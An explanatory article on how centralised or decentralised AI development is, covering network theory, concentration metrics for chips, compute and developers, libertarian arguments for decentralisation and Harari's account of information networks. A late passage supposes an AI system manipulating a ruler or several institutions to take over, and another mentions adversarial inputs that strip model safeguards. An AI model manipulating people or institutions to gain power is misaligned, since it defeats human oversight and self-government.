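# Centralisation and decentralisation in AI development and information networks

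## What it means for AI to be centralised or decentralised

Centralisation in artificial intelligence (AI) is the concentration of AI systems, or of the resources and decisions behind them, in a few places or among a few people or organisations. Decentralisation is their spread over many. Both terms predate AI. Engineers apply them to the shape of communication networks, economists to markets, political theorists to government, and cryptocurrency designers to computer networks that no single company runs. In AI, people disagree about which arrangement is more resilient, varied and safe. The dispute is hard to follow because the same system can be called centralised or decentralised depending on what one measures.

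ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, can correctly be described as either decentralised or centralised, depending on whether one counts the machines and their owners or the parties that decide what it does. OpenAI owns very few of the chips it uses and rents the rest, mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, according to *AI Chip Owners*, a set of estimates from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI. But OpenAI alone chooses which model answers and which requests the chatbot refuses.

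### The shape of a network

Paul Baran was an engineer at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation working for the US Air Force. In the early 1960s he wanted several hundred communications stations to be able to exchange messages after an enemy attack. *On Distributed Communications* (Baran, 1964) reduced all networks to two components: the star, in which every station connects to one hub, and the mesh, in which stations connect to their neighbours without a hub.

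A centralised network is a single star, and a distributed network is a mesh. A decentralised network, in Baran's sense, lies between them. It joins several small stars into a larger one, perhaps with an extra link, so that traffic does not always depend on a single point. Most people now mean something stricter by "decentralised". Baran thought this design was inadequate because an enemy could still cut communications by destroying a few hubs, and he went on to simulate attacks on meshes.

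A network's shape describes how its stations are linked but doesn't determine who owns them. Baran designed his mesh network for an air force, so it would have served a single chain of command even though it had no hub.

### Machines, owners and shared state

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, tried to clear this up in a 2017 essay that FEE, an American free-market foundation, republished. He called the usual diagram of network shapes "completely unhelpful", and pointed out that two popular explanations online gave the labels "decentralized" and "distributed" opposite meanings. In their place he put three questions, which he took to be largely independent of one another:

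- *Architectural* decentralisation: how many physical computers make up the system, and how many of them can fail at once before it stops?
- *Political* decentralisation: how many people or organisations ultimately control those computers?
- *Logical* decentralisation: can the system do without a single shared state? Buterin's test is to imagine cutting it in half, users and providers together, and to ask whether both halves would go on working.

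A traditional corporation is centralised on all three axes, with one chief executive, one head office and no way to split it. English is decentralised on all three, because two speakers in one town need not agree with two speakers in another. Buterin was most interested in a mixed case, the blockchain, which is the shared ledger behind a cryptocurrency. Many computers hold copies of it and, in principle, nobody controls it, but all the copies must agree, so it is logically centralised. He also mentioned content delivery networks, which store copies of web pages on machines around the world. These networks pass the cutting test, but each belongs to one company. Buterin described these placements as rough and debatable.

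The axes influence one another. Keeping machines in one place tends to give power to whoever runs them, but an online community can use a single company's forum and still hold more power than the owner, as long as its members would all leave if the owner misbehaved. A shared state makes the other two kinds of decentralisation harder. People who must agree on one record cannot resolve a dispute by splitting up.

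In *The Four Horsemen of Centralization*, Ali Yahya (2018) of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz argued that only one of the three meanings deserves the word "decentralisation", because computer scientists already have good terms for the other two. They call a system on many machines "redundant" or "fault tolerant", and a system with one shared state "unified". Yahya argued that decentralisation should mean the spread of power among a large, representative base of independent people. In his account, the base must be large because a small group is easy to bribe, independent because a large group under one employer's influence is no better than one person, and representative because even independent controllers may have interests opposed to those of the users. Yahya also distinguished the powers to decide who takes part, enforce the rules, change the rules, and profit from them. He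 thought the power to change the rules was in many ways the most important, because its holder can easily use it to gain the others.

This seems right as a description of everyday speech, since people who complain that AI is too centralised rarely mean that the computers are too close together. But whoever owns the machines, their location affects what a fire can destroy or what an inspector can find. The word can still be used for all three axes, as long as an adjective specifies which one is meant. Yahya's conditions are also useful because they explain why a long list of owners is weak evidence of decentralisation.

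### Two ways to measure concentration

The Herfindahl index (or Herfindahl-Hirschman index) comes from competition policy. It is the sum of the squares of each firm's percentage share of a market. According to the Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* page, it ranges from close to zero for a market of many small firms to 10,000 for a monopoly. American regulators treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated. Under the department's *Guideline 1*, they presume that a merger in such a market harms competition if it adds more than 100 points to the index.

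The Nakamoto coefficient comes from cryptocurrency and is named after Bitcoin's pseudonymous inventor. It is the smallest number of parties who together hold a majority, which the University of Edinburgh's *Consensus Layer* page defines as more than 50% of the resources.

Suppose that six cloud companies hold 35, 25, 15, 10, 10 and 5 per cent of a country's AI computing power. The Herfindahl index is

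35² + 25² + 15² + 10² + 10² + 5² = 1,225 + 625 + 225 + 100 + 100 + 25 = 2,300.

The Nakamoto coefficient is 2, because the largest company does not have a majority and the two largest together have 60%. If the companies with 25% and 15% merged, the index would rise by 750 points to 3,050, which would alarm a regulator, but the coefficient would still be 2. The index is useful for studying prices and customers' choice because it responds to any change in relative size. The coefficient is a cruder measure of how many parties someone would have to bribe, hack or coerce to take control.

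Srinivasan and Lee proposed the coefficient in *Quantifying Decentralization* (2017). Because a system has several essential parts and an attacker needs to compromise only the weakest one, they proposed computing the coefficient for each part and taking the minimum. For both Bitcoin and Ethereum the minimum was 1, because more than half of the computers on each network ran the same software. They acknowledged that the result depends on which parts are considered essential. Bitcoin would also have scored 1 if they had counted countries instead of companies, since most of its mining capacity was then in China. In the invented example, if all six cloud companies buy their chips from one supplier, the minimum is 1 however evenly they divide the market.

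David Rosenthal was harsher about the coefficient in *Sybil Defense* (2023), a post on his site, DSHR's Blog. He argued that decentralisation is a matter of degree, and that a coefficient between two and five, the usual range for Bitcoin and Ethereum, is not very decentralised. Because the counted parties were also known to coordinate in private, he concluded that the number was useless. That goes a little too far. If each counted party really acts as one, coordination can only reduce the number of independent decision-makers, so the coefficient is an upper limit on that number. A low value is therefore still informative, even though a high one may overstate how decentralised a system is.

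### The layers of AI and how concentrated each one is

An AI model is a computer program whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights, which developers set by training it on large amounts of data. People can control a model at any of seven layers: the chips, the data centres that house them, the training, the finished weights, its deployment to users, the rules it works under, and the information people receive through it.

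**Chips.** The usual unit for comparing AI chips is the H100-equivalent, which expresses a chip's peak speed as a number of Nvidia H100 processors and ignores differences in how useful that speed is in practice. Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* reports that Nvidia shipped 2.96 million H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025, or 65.5% of the total for the five designers covered. Google shipped 976,000, AMD 226,000, Amazon 221,000 and Huawei 132,000. These figures give a Herfindahl index of about 4,800 and a Nakamoto coefficient of 1.

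Nvidia's lead has probably narrowed since. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia’s rivals, from AMD to Google* (2026) put Nvidia's share of AI computing power at about three-fifths in November. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* page reports that shipments of Google's TPU chips doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100-equivalents.

More competition among chip designers does little to decentralise manufacturing, because the leading designers rely on the same factories. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data on chip components assumes that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC has about 90% of the world's capacity for the most advanced logic chips (85% to 95%). Virtually all high-end AI chips also use TSMC's packaging technology, which joins the processor to its memory. Packaging and memory were the scarce inputs in 2025, when Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon took more than 90% of the supply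 of both but only about 12% of advanced logic production, according to Epoch AI.

That memory, known as high-bandwidth memory, has three main makers. EconoTimes' *Samsung Narrows SK hynix's HBM Revenue Lead as Share Reaches 33%* (2026) gives their shares of revenue in the second quarter of 2026 as 50% for SK hynix, 33% for Samsung and 18% for Micron (the sum is 101% because of rounding). The Herfindahl index was about 3,900, down from about 4,250 a quarter earlier, when SK hynix had 58%. The Nakamoto coefficient was 1 in the first quarter and either 1 or 2 in the second, depending on whether SK hynix's unrounded share was above half. The leader can change within months even while the number of main makers stays at three. By October, the bank Bernstein estimated that Samsung had moved ahead in the third quarter, according to Kwon's report for a Korean news site, *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월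 전망…번스타인 분석* (2026).

**Data centres.** Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute (the processing power that trains and runs models) at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. According to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world’s compute?*, Google alone holds around a quarter of all the compute sold since 2022, and about three-quarters of that runs on its own chips. These shares imply a Nakamoto coefficient of 3 or 4 for companies. For countries it is 1, because all five companies are American.

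Building AI infrastructure at the scale of the largest companies is expensive for newcomers. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projected in June that the five largest cloud companies would spend $770 billion on capital investment in 2026 and more than $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI also expected that month that the companies' spending would exceed their operating cash flow by the third quarter. Computing capacity is concentrated in large data centres. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* page tracks only 86 sites, which hold an estimated 44% of global AI compute. Even a big Huawei site in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the capacity of the largest site, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

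**Training.** The companies that own compute and the companies that train the most capable models, known as frontier models, overlap only in part. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimated how much five leading developers were using in December 2025:

| Developer | Compute in use (H100-equivalents) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
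| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

The intervals are wide enough that the order of the top two is uncertain. The ranking also doesn't show that OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their compute. Anthropic's main suppliers are Amazon and Google, and Google competes with it. Power at this layer is therefore split between the developer, which decides what to train, and the supplier, which decides whether to renew the lease.

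Frontier developers still use a minority of the world's compute. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (now SpaceXAI) together used 20–30% of it in 2025, but Epoch AI thinks the top developers may use a much larger share within a few years.

**Weights.** Anyone who has a model's weights and enough hardware can run the model. Some developers keep their weights secret, while others release open-weight models that anyone can download, run and modify. In the first months of 2026, the best open models trailed the best closed ones by about four months on Epoch AI's index of capabilities. People who can accept that delay can choose from several developers and don't need a supplier's ongoing permission, so weights are the least concentrated of the layers where concentration can be measured.

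**Deployment, rules and information.** Figures are scarcer here, but OpenAI's products reach around one billion people. The large cloud companies also sell access to other developers' models, both closed and open, so a customer who switches models may stay with the same host. Within the law, the developer of a closed model sets its rules, such as what it refuses and who may use it. Anyone with a copy of an open-weight model can change many of these rules. A few projects go further than releasing weights. Marin, for example, runs its model-building experiments in public.

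AI also affects the information people get outside chatbots. Google puts AI-written overviews into its search results, and both Google and Meta use large models to choose what appears in people's feeds. Besides influencing what a great many people read, Google designs chips, owns more compute than anyone else, trains frontier models and rents computing power to a rival. The Herfindahl index and the Nakamoto coefficient don't measure this reach across layers when they are applied to one layer at a time.

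### Three cases

The axes and the layers together allow a more exact description than either word alone.

| System | Architectural | Political | Logical | Layers in few hands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed chatbot served from many data centres | Decentralised | Centralised | Mixed | All seven |
| Downloadable open-weight model | Decentralised | Decentralised in use, centralised in training | Decentralised | Chips, usually training |
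| Model trained by volunteers over the internet | Decentralised | Many owners of machines, often few authors of the protocol | Centralised during training | Chips, often the rules of training |

The closed chatbot resembles Buterin's content delivery network. Each data centre holds a full copy of the weights, so if a broken cable split the service in two, both halves could in principle keep answering questions, but accounts, billing and updates depend on records that the whole service shares. Politically, the service is fully centralised, because one company can change or withdraw every copy.

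With an open-weight model, the developer gives up that ability on release. Users can alter their copies in different ways, so the copies may not give the same answers. The next version still usually depends on one organisation, which paid for the original training and will decide whether to pay for more and whether to publish the result. Users also need chips, most of which come from the same few suppliers.

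Volunteer training is the easiest of the three to misjudge. *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (Toth and Oprisa, 2026) objects that "whoever controls the largest clusters controls the frontier" and proposes splitting a model into blocks small enough for modest machines. In each round, a coordinator or a group of peers publishes a block's current weights. Workers train their copies separately and send back the changes. The system averages the changes that arrive before a deadline, and the next round starts from the result. The workers may be strangers on different continents, but they are all training one model. On this axis, volunteer training is like a blockchain and unlike the English language, because if the network were cut in half, the two halves would begin to train different models.

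How politically decentralised such a project is depends on who wrote the protocol, who runs the coordinator and who may join. Some projects, such as the one that trained Covenant-72B over the internet, are permissionless, meaning that anyone who follows the protocol can take part without an owner's approval. Even then, in Yahya's terms, being able to take part does not by itself give people the power to change the rules.

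### What a good arrangement would achieve

*Resilience* is the share of a system's function that remains after a stated shock. Baran measured it as the percentage of stations that survive an attack and stay connected to the largest group of survivors. He counted smaller, cut-off groups as lost because he wanted the survivors to act as one body. That measure suits a military command but not an open-weight model on a laptop, which works just as well when the connection fails. The shock needs to be stated because a service that survives a flooded data centre may not survive its owner's bankruptcy.

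*Diversity* is the degree to which models, sources and decision-makers differ, so that they do not all make the same mistake at once. Having many of them does not guarantee diversity. Buterin gave the example of an aircraft with four engines, which is safer than an aircraft with one unless all four came from the same factory with the same fault. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one defect disables several parts that people had thought independent. Similarly, if a thousand companies screen job applicants with the same model, they tend to make the same errors even though each company decides separately. This condition is usually called monoculture.

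*Safety* here means that serious harm to people is unlikely and, if it happens, limited. The harm may come from a system that acts in ways nobody intended, from a user who misuses it, or from those in control who abuse their position. An arrangement can reduce one of these dangers and increase another. Safety can also conflict with resilience, because whatever makes a system hard to destroy also makes it hard to stop. The owner of a closed chatbot can withdraw the model everywhere within hours, whether it has a dangerous flaw or works well, but nobody can do this once thousands of people have downloaded a model.

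## The technologist and libertarian case for decentralisation

Some programmers, cryptographers and investors see an AI model that nobody can withdraw as a protection, though a regulator may see it as a hazard. Many of them are libertarians, who want as little government as possible. They developed their arguments about the internet and digital money, mostly in the 1990s, and later applied them to AI.

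An early source of this case was the Cypherpunks, a loose group that wrote software to keep private communication private. Timothy May, one of its founders, gave it a radical programme. In *Crypto Anarchy and Virtual Communities*, May (1994) called a world of unbreakable encryption the online form of anarcho-capitalism, a society that runs on private contracts without a state. In 1996, the United States passed a law restricting indecent speech online. John Perry Barlow, a co-founder of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, responded with *A Declaration of the Independence of Cyberspace* (Barlow, 1996), which told the world's governments: "You have no sovereignty where we gather." He expected that people online would settle their own conflicts and that their own form of governance would emerge.

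The investor Peter Thiel applied the argument to AI in January 2018, telling an audience, "Crypto is libertarian and AI is communist" (Stanford, 2018). CTOvision quotes a plainer version from the same discussion, in which crypto is "decentralizing" and AI is "centralizing".

The case is scattered over many texts, and few of their writers would accept all of it. Put together, it has five premises:

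1. If someone can capture a centre of power, sooner or later someone will.
2. Rulers respond better to people who can leave (exit) than to people who can only complain or vote (voice).
3. Open entry produces more experiments.
4. A system without a centre has no single point at which anyone can coerce it or break it.
5. Protocols, meaning rules that software carries out, can replace trust in persons.

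If all five hold, people should spread control over AI widely and design the technology to keep it that way, because good leaders will not stay good or stay in charge.

### Capture

Thiel gave a longer version of the argument in a 2019 talk, which Mind Matters' *Peter Thiel* (2021) transcribed in part. He said that in 1969 people expected a few large computers to run everything, and in 1999 they expected the internet to break up authority. By 2019 they expected Google, and governments like Google, to control the world's information. He thought AI suits a central ruler because computers hold more information about people than people have about themselves. He bet that the trend would reverse towards decentralisation.

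Marc Andreessen, co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), is suspicious of institutions in general. The enemies of progress listed in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023) include institutions that once sought truth but are now "compromised and corroded". He argues that without competitors, they have no reason to care about the people they serve.

Taken literally, the premise can't be disproved, since an honest institution may always be captured tomorrow. It could be tested if it put a number on the risk. Suppose a single institution controls AI and has a 2% chance of being captured each year. Over 35 years, the chance that it is captured is about 51%. With five independent institutions, each with the same risk, the chance that all five are captured is about 3%, but the chance that at least one is captured is about 97%. So even if the premise is right, it supports decentralisation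 only where capturing one of several institutions would do limited harm.

For AI, the premise implies that whoever controls the leading closed models will eventually use the models' refusals, rankings or user records for private or political ends, whatever the founders intended. Evidence that courts, boards or regulators had long prevented such abuse by powerful developers would count against the premise.

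China has become a poor example for Thiel's argument that AI is "communist". Thiel said that Communist China loves AI and dislikes crypto, which was supposed to show AI's affinity with central control. But *You Don’t Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race* (Brukhman, 2026), an article in favour of decentralised training, reports that roughly 80% of American AI start-ups build on China's open-source models. China now supplies much of what the decentralisers use, so "communist" describes the technology as a whole rather poorly.

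### Exit

Balaji Srinivasan, an entrepreneur and investor, set out the argument about leaving in a 2013 speech to would-be company founders. According to Reason's *Tech Should Make It Easier To Escape Government Control*, he borrowed his terms from a 1970 book by the economist Albert Hirschman. Voice means changing a system from within, and exit means leaving for a competitor or starting something new. A programmer who dislikes an open-source project can use voice by submitting a correction, or exit by copying the code and starting a rival version. Srinivasan argued that exit strengthens voice, because managers and governments listen more closely when people are leaving.

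Andreessen says markets impose the same discipline, because a seller who fails to attract buyers must learn or close. If the same holds for AI, developers will drop unpopular prices and refusals sooner when their customers can switch easily than when they are locked in. Open weights make leaving even easier, because users can keep using an old version after the developer changes the model.

Hirschman himself warned that exit can weaken voice, because the customers who care most about quality are often the first to leave. Many people affected by AI are also not its customers. A job applicant, for example, cannot switch away from the screening model an employer has chosen.

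*Decentralized Training Looms* (Long, 2024) argues for decentralised AI, but its account of the market raises a further difficulty for Andreessen's unqualified claim that "Markets prevent monopolies and cartels." It was published on the site of Pluralis, a company that wants many owners of ordinary computers to train models together. It describes the market for large general-purpose models as winner-take-all, partly because a better model beats a worse one in every respect. If so, people who are free to switch providers may all switch to the same one. Evidence that easy switching had left several strong developers in business for many years would support Andreessen.

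### Open entry

The most fully developed argument for letting anyone take part comes from software. In *The Cathedral and the Bazaar*, Raymond contrasted programs that a small group perfects in private with Linux, the operating system that Linus Torvalds developed in public with thousands of part-time contributors. Raymond, a programmer, tried Torvalds's method on fetchmail, a program for collecting email. He released new versions at least every ten days or so, wrote often to the testers and asked their opinion on design. The mailing list grew to almost 300 people. A user suggested the most valuable idea, which was to hand incoming mail to the computer's existing delivery program.

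Raymond summed up the lesson as "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow." This works when most contributors don't have to coordinate with one another. If 300 programmers must all coordinate, there are 300 × 299 / 2 = 44,850 pairs. If three of them form a core and coordinate with one another, and each of the other 297 reports to one core member, there are only 300 links. Those outside the core can search for faults in parallel, and because their habits and equipment differ, any given fault is likely to be easy for somebody to find.

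Raymond's bazaar model is less decentralised than its name suggests, because anyone may contribute but a core of typically one to three people decides which contributions to accept. Raymond also conceded that it is very hard to start a project this way, because volunteers need a program that already runs.

Fetchmail is limited evidence because it is one successful project with no comparison group, and Raymond, who ran it, hoped the method would work. He also argues that Linux would have collapsed if the principle were false, but this shows only that having many people read the code can be enough, not that it usually is. Open code doesn't always get skilled review. Heartbleed, a serious flaw in OpenSSL, an open-source encryption library that much of the web relied on, was there for about two years before researchers reported it in 2014.

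Another reason the argument applies only partly to AI is that the machines needed to train a frontier model are scarce. Raymond wrote that in a world of cheap computers "the only really limiting resource is skilled attention". That still describes much of the work of adapting a finished model. Long's examples of useful things people make from open weights include image generators for particular fields and voice-cloning versions of a speech model. Weights are also harder to inspect than source code, so a user can show that a model fails without being able to identify what in the weights causes the failure.

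So the premise gives good reason to expect more variety in the uses and adaptations of AI than in frontier training. Even for uses and adaptations, the premise would look weaker if thousands of adaptations turned out to be slight variants of two or three base models, or if a few rich laboratories tried more designs that differed substantially than all the outsiders together. Andreessen adds Friedrich Hayek's argument that the useful knowledge is held by people far from the centre, where a planner cannot see it.

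### No centre to attack

The Cypherpunk Eric Hughes wrote in 1993 that "a widely dispersed system can't be shut down." Barlow likewise told governments that they had no means of enforcement that people online had reason to fear.

Copyright was an early test of this idea, and Wired's *It’s Been 20 Years Since This Man Declared Cyberspace Independence* (2016) suggests it is perhaps Barlow's strongest example. Napster, a music-sharing service, kept a central index of who had which song, and it closed after an American court ruled against it in 2001. BitTorrent, whose users pass pieces of files directly to one another, has survived many lawsuits. Bitcoin likewise survived a Chinese ban, although much of its mining had been in China.

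Architectural decentralisation protects a system from breakdown, but protecting it from coercion requires political decentralisation. The Silk Road drug market hid its users' identities and took payment in Bitcoin, but it had one chief administrator, Ross Ulbricht. *No Exit Opportunities*, Farrell's critique of Silicon Valley's political thought, describes Ulbricht assigning libertarian philosophy to the market's book club in 2012. The FBI arrested him the following year, and the site went down. Barlow had conceded in his declaration that governments would still rule people's bodies, so they could still arrest an administrator.

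The premise implies that open-weight AI models will outlast bans and bankruptcies. It seems right that copies of the models would survive, but the premise would fail in practice if governments could make those copies useless by controlling the few chip suppliers or the companies that host models, or if a single software fault disabled most of the copies at once.

Srinivasan responded to the worry that a system without an off switch is dangerous in The Cognitive Revolution's *Balaji Srinivasan on Polytheistic AI, Human-AI Symbiosis, and Prospects for AI Control* (December 2023). Researchers had beaten a superhuman Go program with a strategy that any good human player would have defeated. Srinivasan conjectured that anyone with a model's weights can find inputs of this kind, and so can always break the model. On this view, "open weights means safety", and a world with many AI "gods" is safer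 than a world with one.

The idea was offered as a conjecture, and there are several objections to it. The defender must find the input in time and get it to a system that may not accept messages from strangers. The same access lets an attacker find inputs that remove a model's safeguards. The conjecture is also hard to reconcile with Hughes's prediction that nobody could shut such a system down, because it implies that anybody could crash one.

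### Protocols in place of trust

In *The God Protocols*, the computer scientist and legal scholar Nick Szabo (1997) imagined a deity as the ideal intermediary. People would send it their secrets, and it would work out the result, return it and reveal nothing else. Since real intermediaries are human, Szabo wanted protocols to do as much of this work as possible.

In *Trusted Third Parties Are Security Holes*, Szabo (2001) took up a proposal to replace the word "trusts" with "is vulnerable to". Web browsers, for example, relied on certificate authorities, companies that vouch for a website's identity. The encryption software cost a few dollars per user, but the leading authority charged several hundred dollars for a certificate. Everyone who used the system was also exposed to that authority's mistakes.

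One alternative is to spread the trust over several parties. A mix network passes a message through a chain of relays, and the sender stays private as long as at least one relay is honest. If each of five relays has an independent 20% chance of being dishonest, the chance that all five are dishonest and privacy fails is 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000. But the message arrives only if every relay is working. If each works 95% of the time, the message gets through only 0.95⁵, or 77%, of the time. Szabo acknowledged the drawback that senders must resend lost messages.

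Another technique, remote attestation, uses a special chip to confirm which program a server is running. An AI company's customer could in principle use it to check that the company had not secretly substituted a different model, but would still have to trust the maker of the chip. Szabo acknowledged that no protocol completely removes the need for trust and that established intermediaries such as Visa are valuable. He said that a protocol usually replaces a third party with a simpler one and some mathematics.

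The claim that protocols can reduce the need for trust is easier to defend than the claim that they can replace it. A protocol can prove which model produced an answer, but not that the answer is true or wise. In *The Crypto Anarchist Manifesto*, May expected reputations to matter more in anonymous dealings than credit ratings did at the time, so people would still have to trust one another, though under pseudonyms. Long argued that nothing fundamental blocks decentralised training, but left for later the question of how to verify that strangers have done the computing they say they did. A network whose participants could check one another's training work with little extra computation, and whose founders never needed to step in, would be good evidence that protocols can replace trust. Repeated emergency decisions by a few developers would count against it.

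### Four strands and a test case

People often speak of these writers as one movement, but they want different things.

- *Market libertarians*, such as Thiel and Andreessen, chiefly fear the state and rely on competition.
- *Open-source developers*, such as Raymond, want people to be able to read, change and share the work.
- *Crypto builders*, such as Szabo, want to remove intermediaries. Chris Dixon, an investor in this camp, argues that blockchains can move economic power back to the network's edges, according to Conversations with Tyler's *Chris Dixon on Blockchains, AI, and the Future of the Internet* (2025).
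- *Pluralists* fear private monopoly as well as government. Buterin and Weyl, in *Liberation Through Radical Decentralization*, complain that elites are monopolising technology, but they also oppose a retreat from markets and international cooperation.

The strands overlap, and Vitalik Buterin belongs to the last two. People within the same strand also disagree. Thiel thought Silicon Valley far too fond of AI, whereas Andreessen holds that people will die if AI is slowed down. In April 2026, Buterin debated Guillaume Verdon, founder of Extropic, in a16z's *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* (2026) on whether anyone can or should steer AI's progress. Buterin favours "defensive acceleration", which means building protective technologies first.

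A law forcing every frontier developer to publish its weights would further divide these advocates of decentralisation. It would disperse the weights faster than any market, but by state command. Andreessen, who names statism as an enemy, would have to object. Raymond expects open projects to win because skilled people put more time into them, and he does not think keeping code secret is morally wrong, so he has little reason to compel anyone. A crypto builder could point out that the law's enforcer would be another trusted third party. Barlow's declaration could support either side, since it rejects both the state's authority and property in ideas.

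Pluralists have the best reasons to consider such a law, because they are concerned with the power of companies as well as governments. Yann LeCun, a leading AI researcher, made a related argument for open models in a 2024 remark quoted in notes by the Millerman School. He said that people need diverse AI assistants for the same reason they need a diverse press. That might justify public money for open models, but it is a weaker argument for compulsion, since a free press also decides for itself what to publish.

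### Who stands to gain

Several of these advocates make money if others take their advice. Andreessen's firm invests in cryptocurrency projects and states on its website that in doing so it acts "in its own financial interest", which may differ from that of other holders. The firm also employed Yahya when he wrote his essay on centralisation, and it gives Srinivasan a regular platform, as in a16z's *Balaji Srinivasan* (2025). Srinivasan is an investor, a former partner at the firm and a former chief technology officer of Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange. Buterin co-founded Ethereum. Long's article appears on the site of a company that offers what the article recommends, and Long thanks Brukhman for comments on a draft, so their articles are not independent of each other.

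Thiel co-founded PayPal, which began as an attempt to free money from central control, but he also co-founded Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to governments. The historian Quinn Slobodian (2024) thinks such combinations show how shallow the anti-state principle is, and that Silicon Valley's opposition to the state disappears once the state becomes a major client.

A financial interest does not make an argument wrong, and readers can check the reasoning about relays or debugging without knowing who owns what. The interest matters more for forecasts, such as Brukhman's claim that the winner of the AI race may not be a nation. Szabo made a similar complaint about the other side, that auditors and lawyers favour security designs that require their services. By the same reasoning, token holders can be expected to favour designs that need tokens.

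## What scholars of information networks say

Historians, lawyers and media scholars have studied many of the networks that inspired the technologists, usually with no commercial stake in their conclusions. Like the technologists, they distrust concentrated power, but they doubt that removing a visible centre gets rid of it. The best known is the Israeli historian Yuval Noah Harari, whose book *Nexus* (2024) treats churches, armies, states and companies as information networks, meaning groups of people who can act together because of the information they exchange.

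### Truth and order

Harari starts from the idea that information connects people before it informs them. In *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, an interview with Gardels for the magazine Noema, he says that people have made billions of portraits of Jesus, none of them authentic because nobody knows what he looked like. The story of Jesus and its images still united billions of people over almost 2,000 years, for charity as well as for crusades.

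Harari contrasts this with a "naive view of information", which he says is common in Silicon Valley. On that view, more information brings more truth, so the remedy for lies is a freer flow of information. Harari thinks truth is at a disadvantage when information flows freely. A truthful account of the Roman Empire needs experts with ten years' training in ancient languages and inscriptions, and the result may be complicated and unwelcome. Anyone can invent a false account in minutes and make it as simple and flattering as readers like. In a passage from the book quoted in Goodreads' *Nexus Quotes*, he concludes that "in a completely free information fight, truth tends to lose." People who want the truth therefore have to pay for institutions that look for it, such as universities, newspapers and courts.

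A network also needs order, meaning enough agreement for many people to work together. Harari's example is an atomic bomb, which won't explode if its designers ignore physics. But a physicist can't build one alone. She needs miners, engineers and farmers, and an ideology or a religion will motivate them better than an equation. Harari thinks this is why people who understand physics usually take orders from people who understand ideology.

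Truth and order can conflict in an information network. Open inquiry may undermine the story that holds the network together, but protecting that story may suppress facts that the network needs. Stalin's government backed Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist who rejected genetics, and imprisoned the geneticist Nikolai Vavilov, who died in custody. This kept biologists obedient but badly damaged Soviet biology.

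### Dictatorship and democracy as networks

Words on the Line's *A Way with Words, Part 3* (2024) quotes the book's definition of a dictatorship as "a centralized information network, lacking strong self-correcting mechanisms." A democracy is a distributed network with strong self-correcting mechanisms, which are institutions that find and repair the network's errors, such as courts, a free press or peer review. In a dictatorship, all information is supposed to flow to one hub, which sends back orders. A lot of information reaches the capital in a democracy too, but companies, associations and private people settle many matters among themselves without asking permission.

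Harari uses "distributed" and "decentralised" as synonyms. In Baran's terms, most democracies are decentralised rather than distributed networks, since ministries, courts and broadcasters are large hubs. Harari, though, is writing about political decentralisation.

Harari's definition combines dispersed decisions with the correction of errors, but the two don't always go together. An airline can take all its decisions at head office and still investigate every accident thoroughly. A rumour can spread through thousands of chat groups that have no leader and no way of correcting it. Harari recognises that dispersed decisions are not enough. He told Gardels that elections alone cannot protect a democracy, because a ruler who controls the courts and the media can hold an election every four years and win 90% of the vote. According to Kirkus Reviews, he also rejects the idea that democracy simply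 means majority rule.

He also sees a danger in anarchy, and places democracy between it and dictatorship. He argues that if a country splits into hostile tribes, each election becomes a war of survival and the losers have no reason to accept the result. He therefore thinks large democracies need a cohesive national community, which a market or a protocol does not supply.

### What AI changes for a dictator

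Harari thinks the Soviet Union failed because officials at the centre could not process all the information that reached them. They made bad economic decisions that nobody could correct. In the United States, information went to many places, and voters could replace officials who failed.

AI might remove the problem of overload, because extra data that would overwhelm a human planner tends to make an AI system better. In *AI is not all good news for dictators*, an interview for the Romanian news site Spotmedia, Harari suggests that replacing officials with AI might make Soviet-style networks superior. AI could also relieve a shortage of spies. At its height, Romania's secret police, the Securitate, had about 40,000 agents and 400,000 informers, and it still couldn't watch everyone all the time. Phones, cameras and AI could do this with far fewer people.

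Harari presents the economic argument as a prominent hypothesis rather than a forecast. He also raises a strong objection, which is that AI makes mistakes too, and a dictatorship would still lack courts and newspapers to catch them. The objection may also apply to democracies. Philosophy Now's review, *Nexus by Yuval Noah Harari*, warns that errors would go uncorrected if AI displaced all other sources of information.

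AI also endangers dictators themselves. Harari points out that no democratic revolution ever toppled a Roman emperor, but generals, governors and relatives overthrew or manipulated dozens of them. An AI system that filtered what a ruler read and drafted the ruler's options would be a similarly powerful subordinate. To take over, it would need to manipulate only one person, and autocrats are often paranoid. In the United States, an AI that manipulated the president might still face opposition from Congress, the Supreme Court, state governors, the media and large companies.

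This protection depends on the institutions being independent. Suppose an AI system has a 30% chance of manipulating any one institution and needs to manipulate five. If the outcomes are independent, it has a 0.3⁵ chance, or about 0.24%, of manipulating all five. In a monoculture, where all five take advice from the same model, the probability could approach 30%.

### What reviewers dispute

Several reviewers think Harari oversimplifies. The historian Niall Ferguson (2025), in *The Doom Nexus*, describes the book's warnings about AI as alarmism "based on shallow scholarship". *The Fantastical Scenarios of Yuval Noah Harari*, in the libertarian magazine Reason, says he "passes over inconvenient details". Daniel Immerwahr, writing in The Atlantic and quoted in The Week, refers to Harari's "taste for provocative simplifications". Konch (2025), however, finds the book timely and incisive in *Review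 of "Nexus"*.

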